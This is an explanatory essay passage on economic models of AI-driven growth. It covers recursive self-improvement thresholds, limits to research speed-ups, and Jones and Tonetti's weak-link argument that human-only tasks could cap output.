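*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, responds to Davidson's report and to the first version of Erdil and Besiroglu's review. It calls both useful as thought experiments but limited in method. Its main objection is that the conclusion follows almost automatically once labour drops out of the production function. In Y = BK, the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it were slightly lower, diminishing returns would eventually end growth from capital alone, and if it were slightly higher, output would accelerate towards infinity.

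This is a serious objection to any claim about the distant future, but a small departure from 1 matters little over a few decades. Suppose capital starts by growing 30% a year with an exponent of 0.95. After it has multiplied a thousandfold, it still grows about 20% a year. With an exponent of 0.8, it would grow less than 4% a year at that point. The forecast therefore depends on the share of output that comes from things investment cannot increase, and today's income shares are the only rough guide to that.

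The essay also questions whether gains in one industry add up to gains for the whole economy. If a pizzeria keeps becoming more productive, it will soon have customers who would prefer a hamburger, and its recipes do not help anyone make hamburgers. This objection applies mainly to models in which ideas produce increasing returns. Growth from capital alone needs only constant returns, meaning that twice as many machines of every kind make twice as many goods of every kind.

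Another of its examples is Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker worth little. Trammell and Korinek also compare robots to immigrants, but conclude that when immigrants have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once investment has provided the extra equipment, unless land or something else is fixed. Qatar shows how little additional workers are worth when nothing else grows with them, whereas the machine economy also builds the equipment they need.

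The essay's argument about consumption is harder to answer. People remain the final customers, and each has 24 hours a day and a limited capacity to enjoy goods, so if owners of capital reinvested everything, output would outgrow demand and profits would collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu accept a version of this worry. Population growth can double output by adding workers and consumers together, but machine workers add no human consumers, so the extra output must make each person much richer. They reply that there is plenty of room for this, since raising everyone in a rich country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply GDP without any new technology. But at 30% growth a year, output per person rises a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so that room would last for less time than it seems.

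The essay predicts that AI will raise growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and calls sustained growth of 30% hard to imagine. It cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts each year, not constant percentages, and that the pace changed suddenly a few times as technologies such as electricity spread. If that pattern holds, AI would make the yearly additions larger, but they would again shrink as a percentage of the total. But Philippon's pattern comes from economies in which people did the work. In the formula sB − δ, even constant yearly additions to B raise the growth rate every year, so this pattern would slow growth again only if workers, land or something else stayed scarce.

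## AI that does research and the feedback loop it creates

An economy that runs on machines can grow by building more of them, even if nobody makes another discovery. Machines that do research would add a second source of growth, because their discoveries would make the next machines better and cheaper. Higher output would pay for more computers, the computers would do more research, and the research would raise output again. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the core of this loop, writing that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

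AI researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from AI that helps its developers to AI that builds its successor alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. I. J. Good took it for granted, but it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

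### When the loop outruns diminishing returns

The idea production function puts the yearly increase in technology at q × R^λ × A^φ. R is research effort, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how recent models turn this into a loop. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort is C × A. Substituting this for R gives

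dA/dt = q × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

The growth rate of A rises over time if λ + φ is above 1, which is the same as

λ / (1−φ) > 1

The left side is the return to research, which is the number of times technology doubles in the long run each time research effort doubles. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| φ | Return to research | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
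|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 0.35 years |
| 0 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years |
| −2 | 0.33 | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years |

With φ at 0.5, all the doublings together take less than 3.5 years, so growth is hyperbolic. Bloom and colleagues' evidence implies a φ of −2 for the American economy as a whole. In a field with that value, the feedback loop would fade even if AI took over every research job, because each doubling of the research workforce produces only a third of a doubling in technology.

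Progress can accelerate even if AI does only part of the research. If AI does a share f of the tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, the condition becomes f × λ / (1−φ) > 1. With a return, λ / (1−φ), of 2, progress accelerates once AI does more than half the work. Good was wrong to think that full automation guarantees an explosion, because the return must still exceed 1.

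### A network of research sectors

Progress in one research field can also speed up others. More efficient software makes it possible to run more AI workers, who can help design better chips, which run still more AI workers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a growth model around a network of such links. They call growth "explosive" if it keeps accelerating, whether or not it reaches 30% a year.

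Their model contains two loops. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be strong enough alone.

Cunningham and colleagues give the exact general condition for growth to accelerate. It uses a square matrix with one row and one column for every stock that research or investment can increase, such as software, chip designs and the number of chips. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1% increase in the column's stock raises the yearly addition to the row's stock. Growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is above 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, and with a single technology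 it equals λ + φ.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that applying the condition to their model takes only three kinds of data: the labour share, the degree of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth in the model accelerates once that share passes 13%.

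A simpler economy than theirs shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, that the number of people is constant, and that the number of AI workers rises by 1%. Research effort in every field then rises by f%. By the historical returns, chips improve by about 5f% and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.33f%. Software improves by about f% if its return is 1. Output rises by f% because AI workers also do ordinary jobs, and by another 0.55f% because TFP is higher, once investment in ordinary equipment has caught up. Spending on chips rises with output, and better chips and software run more workers, so the number of AI workers rises in the next round by

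(5 + 1 + 1 + 0.55) × f = 7.55f%

The loop returns more than it started with if f is above 1/7.55, or 13%. Most of the 7.55 comes from chips, where past research has produced far larger gains than elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about acceleration as automating one in ordinary production. In the simpler economy the ratio is five, so the two models weight these tasks differently, and their agreement on 13% is partly luck.

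In one model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply because each round of the feedback loop adds a fraction of what the previous round added. If that fraction is one-half, the total gain is twice the initial gain, and if it is nine-tenths, the total is ten times the initial gain.

### The six-year singularity

In a simulation that they calibrated to trends in AI progress, output reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. In the simpler economy, full automation of software research contributes 1 × 1 and the other sectors contribute 0.05 × 6.55, for a total of 1.33. Software research alone would put the total exactly at the threshold of 1, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to exceed it. If the return to software research were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.93 and growth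 would not keep accelerating.

The result therefore depends heavily on a return that nobody has measured well. It also depends on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so that enough AI output can make up for slow human work. With a lower elasticity, additional AI workers would add less and less, a problem central to Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset them.

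The six years begin once AI has taken over all software research, so the simulation does not give a calendar date. Davidson and colleagues call this calibration illustrative and add that an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity. Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a large interest in the question, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

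### How far machines can speed up research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not Charles Jones), examines a single step of the loop in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He asks how much faster a research field would advance on the same budget if AI became much better. His answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of it on another.

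Imagine that AI became infinitely productive at the tasks it does. Research would still take time, because people would have to do the remaining tasks. The largest possible speed-up is

1 / (h × (1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

Here h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do, s is the share of research spending that already goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With s at a third, close to American figures, and σ at 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

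| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Even the estimate in the first row is generous, because it is based on AI being able to improve every non-labour input, including laboratories' buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI did only half the work that non-labour inputs do now, infinite intelligence would raise the rate of progress by 44%.

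Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that produces a tenfold speed-up, which requires it to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks. If it takes over 60% of them, it must also be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines, and if it takes over 80%, about 10 times. Dario Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems working far faster than people. Jones argues that even unlimited numbers of these geniuses would not produce a tenfold speed-up if computers could not do at least half of human research tasks.

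Much of this depends on the value of σ, and he has reasonable evidence that it is low. An earlier study he co-wrote, covering hundreds of scientific and technical fields, found a median of about 0.5. But it measured how the contributions of different people combine, and machines may combine with people differently. He also gives the example of his own field, economics. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

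The limits should differ greatly between fields. Drug development and particle physics depend on physical experiments, while pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking. The loop might therefore be strong in software research and weak in most of the fields that raise living standards. Benjamin Jones holds the research budget fixed and measures only the immediate speed-up, so his limits leave out the extra money that faster progress would bring and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

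### The return to software research

The feedback loop accelerates if the return to software research is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, and estimates fall on both sides. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these estimates. The central figures are 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, each with a wide range.

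The return is hard to estimate partly because developers publish little about how fast their software improves. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from a 1.5-fold annual gain in efficiency, for training at small scale, to a tenfold gain for all the software that goes into a model, with others close to threefold. If research effort grew as fast as staff numbers at the leading companies, about 2.4-fold a year, a 1.5-fold gain would imply a return of roughly 0.5, a threefold gain 1.3 and a tenfold gain 2.6. But research effort also includes computing power for experiments. If research effort grew as fast as the total stock of AI chips has, about 3.3-fold a year, a threefold gain would imply a return of only 0.9.

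Tadepalli's model combines the loop with the kind of bottleneck that Benjamin Jones describes. It requires AI to improve at the same time in capability (the share of AI research tasks it can do) and efficiency (the work it gets from each chip on those tasks). If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people soon limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips must cover more tasks, which leaves less computing for each.

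To measure capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli fits a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it.

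When he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Uncertainty about the speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The capability estimate also deserves caution because it implies that software progress alone shrinks the part of AI research that only people can do by about two-thirds every year, which would be very fast. METR's 96 self-contained tasks may be easier for AI than choosing what to study or noticing that a result is wrong.

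### Computing power, experiments and time

Researchers test AI ideas by training models, so a company with unlimited AI researchers could still have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of released models. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out because it counts only the chips that run AI researchers.

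Acceleration could also begin and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where each test takes many.

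One reply to the argument about chips is that better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips. A single company can reinvest this way before AI has any visible effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening, although such loops are slower than those that run through software alone, because chips take time to make.

Ord raises a different problem, the time it takes one generation of AI to build the next. If that time stays at three months, there are only 40 generations in ten years. Each generation could improve by more than the last, which would make growth faster than any exponential, but 40 finite improvements still produce a finite result. A singularity requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, but every training run takes some time. Ord expects a period of accelerating progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle.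 AI capability could still make a very large jump before then.

### Better AI without higher GDP

A company could speed up AI research enormously while the rest of the economy changed little. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help produce goods and services. Only narrow capabilities feed the software loop. An AI system might become superhuman at making code run faster, where a computer can check every attempt, and remain mediocre at running a care home or negotiating a contract, tasks for which there may be little training data.

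Progress could then be fast in coding, mathematics and algorithm design and slow elsewhere. The economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model would also weaken, because it works only if AI raises output outside the laboratory. It is hard to say by how much, since abilities that AI first acquires on easily checked tasks may spread to others, and Cunningham and colleagues call their division a strong simplification. Still, a GDP forecast that starts from the software loop also needs an argument for why the gains would reach the rest of the economy.

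### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues give the most direct estimate of the loop's present strength, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for each AI model. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain needed. By this estimate, the loop is well short of the threshold, though the gain per point has been rising.

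Two of the researchers also work at METR, and in a July note on the same project (METR, 2026) they called the calibration "very loose". They could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration" and did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming. The 9% figure also starts from engineers' reports of their own speed, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The companies' own figures are more dramatic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code by hand, to using chatbots for short snippets, to using agents that edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent appeared, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a chart published by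 OpenAI of the company's median researcher's daily spending on coding agents. Spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, or some $150,000 over a working year.

No outsider has checked these figures, and they do not measure research progress. A company that can produce code cheaply will write more of it, including code that would not have been worth an engineer's time. Spending on agents is an input to research, and researchers may spend heavily on a tool before they know what it is good for.

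METR has tested AI on a research task with a clear score, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. They made only small contributions, but the test was hard because contestants had already found the easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, think AI research agents have so far mostly made the easiest discoveries. If so, each improvement in the agents could bring a burst of discoveries that ends once they have made all those within their ability.

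*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which independently arrives at a similar threshold, shows that rapid AI progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop has passed it. Capabilities can rise quickly because companies are buying more chips and hiring more people, and progress can look ordinary for some time after a loop passes the threshold if each improvement takes long to feed back into research. Telling these cases apart would require figures that the companies have mostly kept private: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

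## Tasks that stay with people and hold total output back

The 13% threshold in the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues depends on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1, and many economists think the true figure is lower. If they are right, machines could do most of the economy's tasks almost for free while total output grew little faster than today, because the tasks people still did would limit output.

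*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. The two Stanford economists build a task-based model, in which people or machines can do each of the many tasks that output requires. They fit the model to American history since 1950, then use it to simulate the future. They caution in the March 2026 version that the numbers may change, and they issued a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research on 23 November.

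### The elasticity of substitution and the Baumol effect

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. If shirts become 1% cheaper relative to haircuts, people buy σ% more shirts relative to haircuts. As shirts get cheaper, the share of spending that goes to them falls if σ is below 1, stays the same if σ is 1, and rises if σ is above 1.

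Suppose a village has 100 workers. Fifty make shirts and fifty cut hair, and each produces one shirt or one haircut a day. The villagers want equal numbers of both whatever they cost, so σ is 0. Then a machine lets each shirt-maker produce ten shirts a day. About 41 shirt-makers become barbers, because otherwise the village would have 450 more shirts than it wants. The village now gets 91 shirts and 91 haircuts a day, 82% more of both than before. If shirts needed no workers, all 100 villagers would cut hair and consumption would be double its original level, but better shirt machines could not raise it any further.

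Prices change too. A shirt-maker now produces ten shirts a day, so barbers must earn the equivalent of ten shirts or they would leave to make shirts. A haircut that cost one shirt now costs ten, and haircuts rise from half of the village's spending to 91%, though barbers work no faster than before. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s using the example of live music. As activities with slow productivity growth take up more of spending, growth in the whole economy falls towards their rate.

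*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that AI will do little for child and elderly care, construction or hospitality, and that manufacturing, law and banking make up only about 20% of the American and British economies. Doubling productivity in those three industries would therefore raise total output by only 20%. Even this overstates the gain, because it values the extra goods at their old prices. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 12%, even if workers moved freely to wherever they were most useful. The article's claim about which industries AI cannot help is weaker, because it depends on how good robots become.

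### Why unlimited output of some tasks leaves the total finite

Economists usually write total output Y in terms of the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, as

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because both exponents are then −1. With two tasks it becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

If each task produces 2 units, Y is 1. If the first task's output rises tenfold to 20, Y rises to 1.82, and if it rises to 200, Y is 1.98. As the first task's output grows without limit, 1/Y₁ approaches zero and Y approaches Y₂, which is 2. Any σ below 1 gives a finite limit, because the exponent on each task is negative and a very large output adds almost nothing to the sum. If σ is 1, Y is the square root of Y₁ × Y₂, which grows without limit as Y₁ does.

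Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this property to AI in 2019. According to Jones and Tonetti, the three argued that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but that growth could still explode if AI did every task in producing both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti call these bottlenecks weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Charles Jones's usual example, given in a 2026 talk to Stanford alumni, is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because a rubber seal failed.

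In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can completely replace workers within any one task, so a machine that can weld needs no welder. But doing more of one task does not make up for a shortage of another, so more welding does not make up for too little nursing.

Weak links also make losses larger than gains. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's model a tenfold productivity gain on tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold loss on the same tasks immediately cuts it by 68%. The 68% corresponds to a σ of about 0.2, and the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used in March gives 39%. Neely gives the example of the airline Delta, whose automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving, delaying more than 1,000 flights. Crews kept planes flying with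 manual workarounds, which the model's immediate loss leaves out. Jones adds that AI could therefore do damage sooner than it brings large benefits, for instance if someone used it to hack the financial system.

### What infinitely productive machines would add

Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer a country would be if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks. Let s be the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks. In the formula for Y, they account for a fraction s of the sum. When their output becomes infinite, their terms vanish and only 1−s of the sum is left. Raising that to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the new output as a multiple of the old:

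gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinite software would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, which they estimate is a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 19% (they report 18%).

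The formula holds the output of all the other tasks fixed, so people who used to write software or process insurance claims produce nothing in it once machines replace them. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks in proportion, each of those tasks would have 1/(1−s) times as much input. Total output would be larger by the same factor, and the exponent would become 1/(1−σ). If the automated tasks make up a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, the gain is then about 78%. Jones and Tonetti do not make this calculation for their one-off examples, but their equation for the productivity of workers does contain the exponent 1/(1−σ), because automation concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks.

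| Share of GDP that machines produce without limit | σ = 0.3, other tasks fixed | σ = 0.3, inputs move | σ = 0.5, other tasks fixed | σ = 0.5, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One-third | 1.19 times | 1.78 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Whether the inputs freed by automation move to other tasks hardly matters when the automated tasks are a small share of GDP, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation when the share is large. If cognitive work were automated, the freed inputs would be nearly all people, about half of the workforce by pay. If they doubled the labour in the remaining human jobs while equipment stayed the same, output would rise by 48%. If investment then restored today's ratio of equipment to output, output would end at about 2.7 times its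 starting level. Spread over 30 years, that would add more than three percentage points to annual growth, although it would still be a one-time rise in output and not a permanent increase in the growth rate.

These larger figures assume that a former accountant would be as good a nurse or electrician as the people who do those jobs now, which could take many years of retraining. Workers can shift their effort more easily within a job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and instead spends the time understanding clients and testing strategies. Radiology has gone a similar way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more of them, with higher pay. Jones's explanation is that the other tasks in the job became more valuable. He expects the opposite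 for Uber drivers, because a machine that can drive does nearly all of their work.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to estimate how much automation contributed to American growth. They find that automating a task adds nothing at the moment of the switch, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving while workers hardly do. As an example of how slowly people improve, they suggest that a graduate today would probably be only a little better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

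They divide TFP growth into two parts. The first is the growth that would have happened if machines hadn't improved faster than people, such as growth from people getting better at their tasks. The second is how much faster machines improve than people, multiplied by capital's share of income. In the March version, the first part was −0.1% a year for private business from 1950 to 2023. Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital's share averaged 35%. The two parts add up to −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which is the actual rate of TFP growth.

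Next they imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but took over no further tasks. With σ below 1, the tasks machines already did would have earned a shrinking share of income as they got cheaper. Capital's share would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, and improvements in machines would have added less to growth each year. TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower.

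| Sector | Automation frozen from | TFP growth per year | Lead of machines over people, points per year | TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds. Private business loses more than any single industry mainly because its freeze begins earlier, so the loss has more time to build up.

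The weakest input is the speed of automation, since no official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate what fraction of each was automated in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and each year took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did. The method also assumes that machines tend to take over tasks that use a lot of labour.

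If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the result for private business no longer holds. Machines might then have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and other sources could account for nearly all TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results in the January 2026 version, and their headline result has changed accordingly. That version found that freezing automation would have removed essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to economic growth at "around half".

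### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop between output and research like those in the previous section. In their model, new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks. They set φ at −2, following Bloom and colleagues. They assume people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection to fit their accounting.

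In the first simulation, AI maintains the lead that machines have had over people in private business since 1950. In the March version, growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The slides for Jones's talk in May show faster growth, reaching 13% by 2040.

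The second simulation is best read as showing a delay of roughly 40 years between when all machines begin to improve like computers and when growth explodes. Its dates should not be taken literally, because it begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, and American output per person has grown far more slowly than that since, even with the rebound from the pandemic.

Jones has since become a paid employee of Anthropic, one of the companies whose products he studies. He took leave from Stanford and started on 30 June 2026, according to the author note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his essay on AI's economic effects. The March simulations predate the job, and they show growth well below the rates that Anthropic's chief executive expects.

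### Why the last tasks decide the outcome

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three endings, which differ only in what happens to the last few tasks.

| The last tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth of output per person in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year |
| The human share shrinks towards zero but never gets there | Stays near 36% | 19% a year in the first simulation, explosive in the second |
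| Machines take over every task by some date | Rises to 100% | Explosive in both |

If people always do some tasks, machines eventually produce so much of everything else that making more of it no longer matters, and the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do. The people who do those tasks end up with all the income. Jones and Tonetti suggest that likely candidates are calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. If no such tasks survive, the economy runs on capital alone, as in the models of full automation.

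In the first simulation, GDP looks the same on all three paths for the next 75 years. How the paths end matters sooner in the second simulation, because machines reach the last tasks within a few decades.

For the middle ending, a single number determines whether growth settles down or explodes. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ (capital phi, not to be confused with φ). It is the percentage by which output per person rises after a 1% rise in total output has worked its way round the loop:

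Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θₗ + s/(1−s) × θₖ)

θₗ and θₖ are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, a 1% rise in output, and so in research spending, adds a third of 1% to the stock of ideas. In the first simulation θₗ is 0.5 and θₖ is 4.13, so Φ is 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13), or 0.95. In the second θₖ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06.

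When Φ is below 1, each trip round the loop adds less than the one before, and growth in output per person settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, this is 19% a year, though the economy would take far longer than a century to get close to that rate. The long-run rate is extremely sensitive to Φ, and would be only 9% if Φ were 0.9. With a constant population, it would be zero.

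When Φ is above 1, each trip around the feedback loop adds more than the last, and growth explodes even if population is constant. A simplified equation without the weak links gives an explosion 23 years after the start of the second simulation. In the full model it takes about 40 years, because slow human tasks hold back output until machines have taken over almost all of them.

### Evidence on the elasticity

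Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, largely because of studies that measure how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a 2022 analysis by Gechert and colleagues that supports an average of 0.3 across published estimates, a 2021 study by Oberfield and Raval with values between 0.5 and 0.7, and a 2025 study by Young with values of about 0.4 to 0.5. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the same tasks and also give them new tasks. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits for σ.

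Computers provide a second kind of evidence. If σ were above 1, the fall in the price of computing since the 1970s would have led businesses to buy so much more of it that its share of income rose. The share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This fall is consistent with a σ below 1 if computers were mostly doing the same tasks more cheaply. The data date from December 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI chips. If the share has risen since, machines may be taking over new tasks faster than before.

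Neither kind of evidence settles whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. Under an approximate version of Jones and Tonetti's formula for Φ, a σ of 0.5 would raise Φ in the first simulation from about 1 to 1.3, enough for growth to eventually explode even without any break from past trends. A σ of 0.2 would lower Φ to about 0.9.

Substitution may also be easier over decades than the estimates show. A builder who cannot get enough labour on site can have most of a house made in a factory, and a listener who cannot afford concerts can stream recordings. Such changes reduce the need for a scarce task without automating it. However, computers' share of income declined over more than twenty years, which suggests that these changes have been too small to push σ above 1.

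### Replies to the weak-link argument

The economists' critics mostly accept that weak links exist, but object that Jones and Tonetti take both σ and the speed of automation from decades when no machine had general abilities. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this case against the January version, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been. He notes that a growth economist ten years ago would have found little in the model unfamiliar, and suggests several changes.

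One change to the model would be to let inventors choose which tasks to work on. The model assumes that a new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. In reality, the tasks that still hold output back would be the most expensive in the economy, and whoever automated them would make a fortune. This incentive would speed up the last stage of automation, but only where the technology is within reach. Care and construction have been expensive for a long time, and machines still don't do much of either.

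Coey would also separate AI research from other research. The model has one stock of ideas for the whole economy, with φ at −2, which obscures the much larger gains from research in fields such as software and chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include those fields but assume that σ is 1. The first model is therefore pessimistic about research in those fields, and the second is optimistic about σ. No published model yet combines fast-improving AI sectors with an economy-wide σ as low as 0.3. Coey adds that AI could change λ and φ themselves by helping scientists search past work and choose better experiments.

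Coey also proposes counting AI systems as digital workers, whose number grows with investment. This changes less than it seems to, because machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do. The disagreement is over how soon machines become good enough at the remaining tasks. Coey also suggests that people and machines might do the hardest tasks together, so that better machines would make the people at the bottleneck faster too. He concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building models with them.

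In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, praises him for taking powerful AI seriously but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest simulation. The forecasts differ mainly because the blogger thinks machines will take over tasks earlier.

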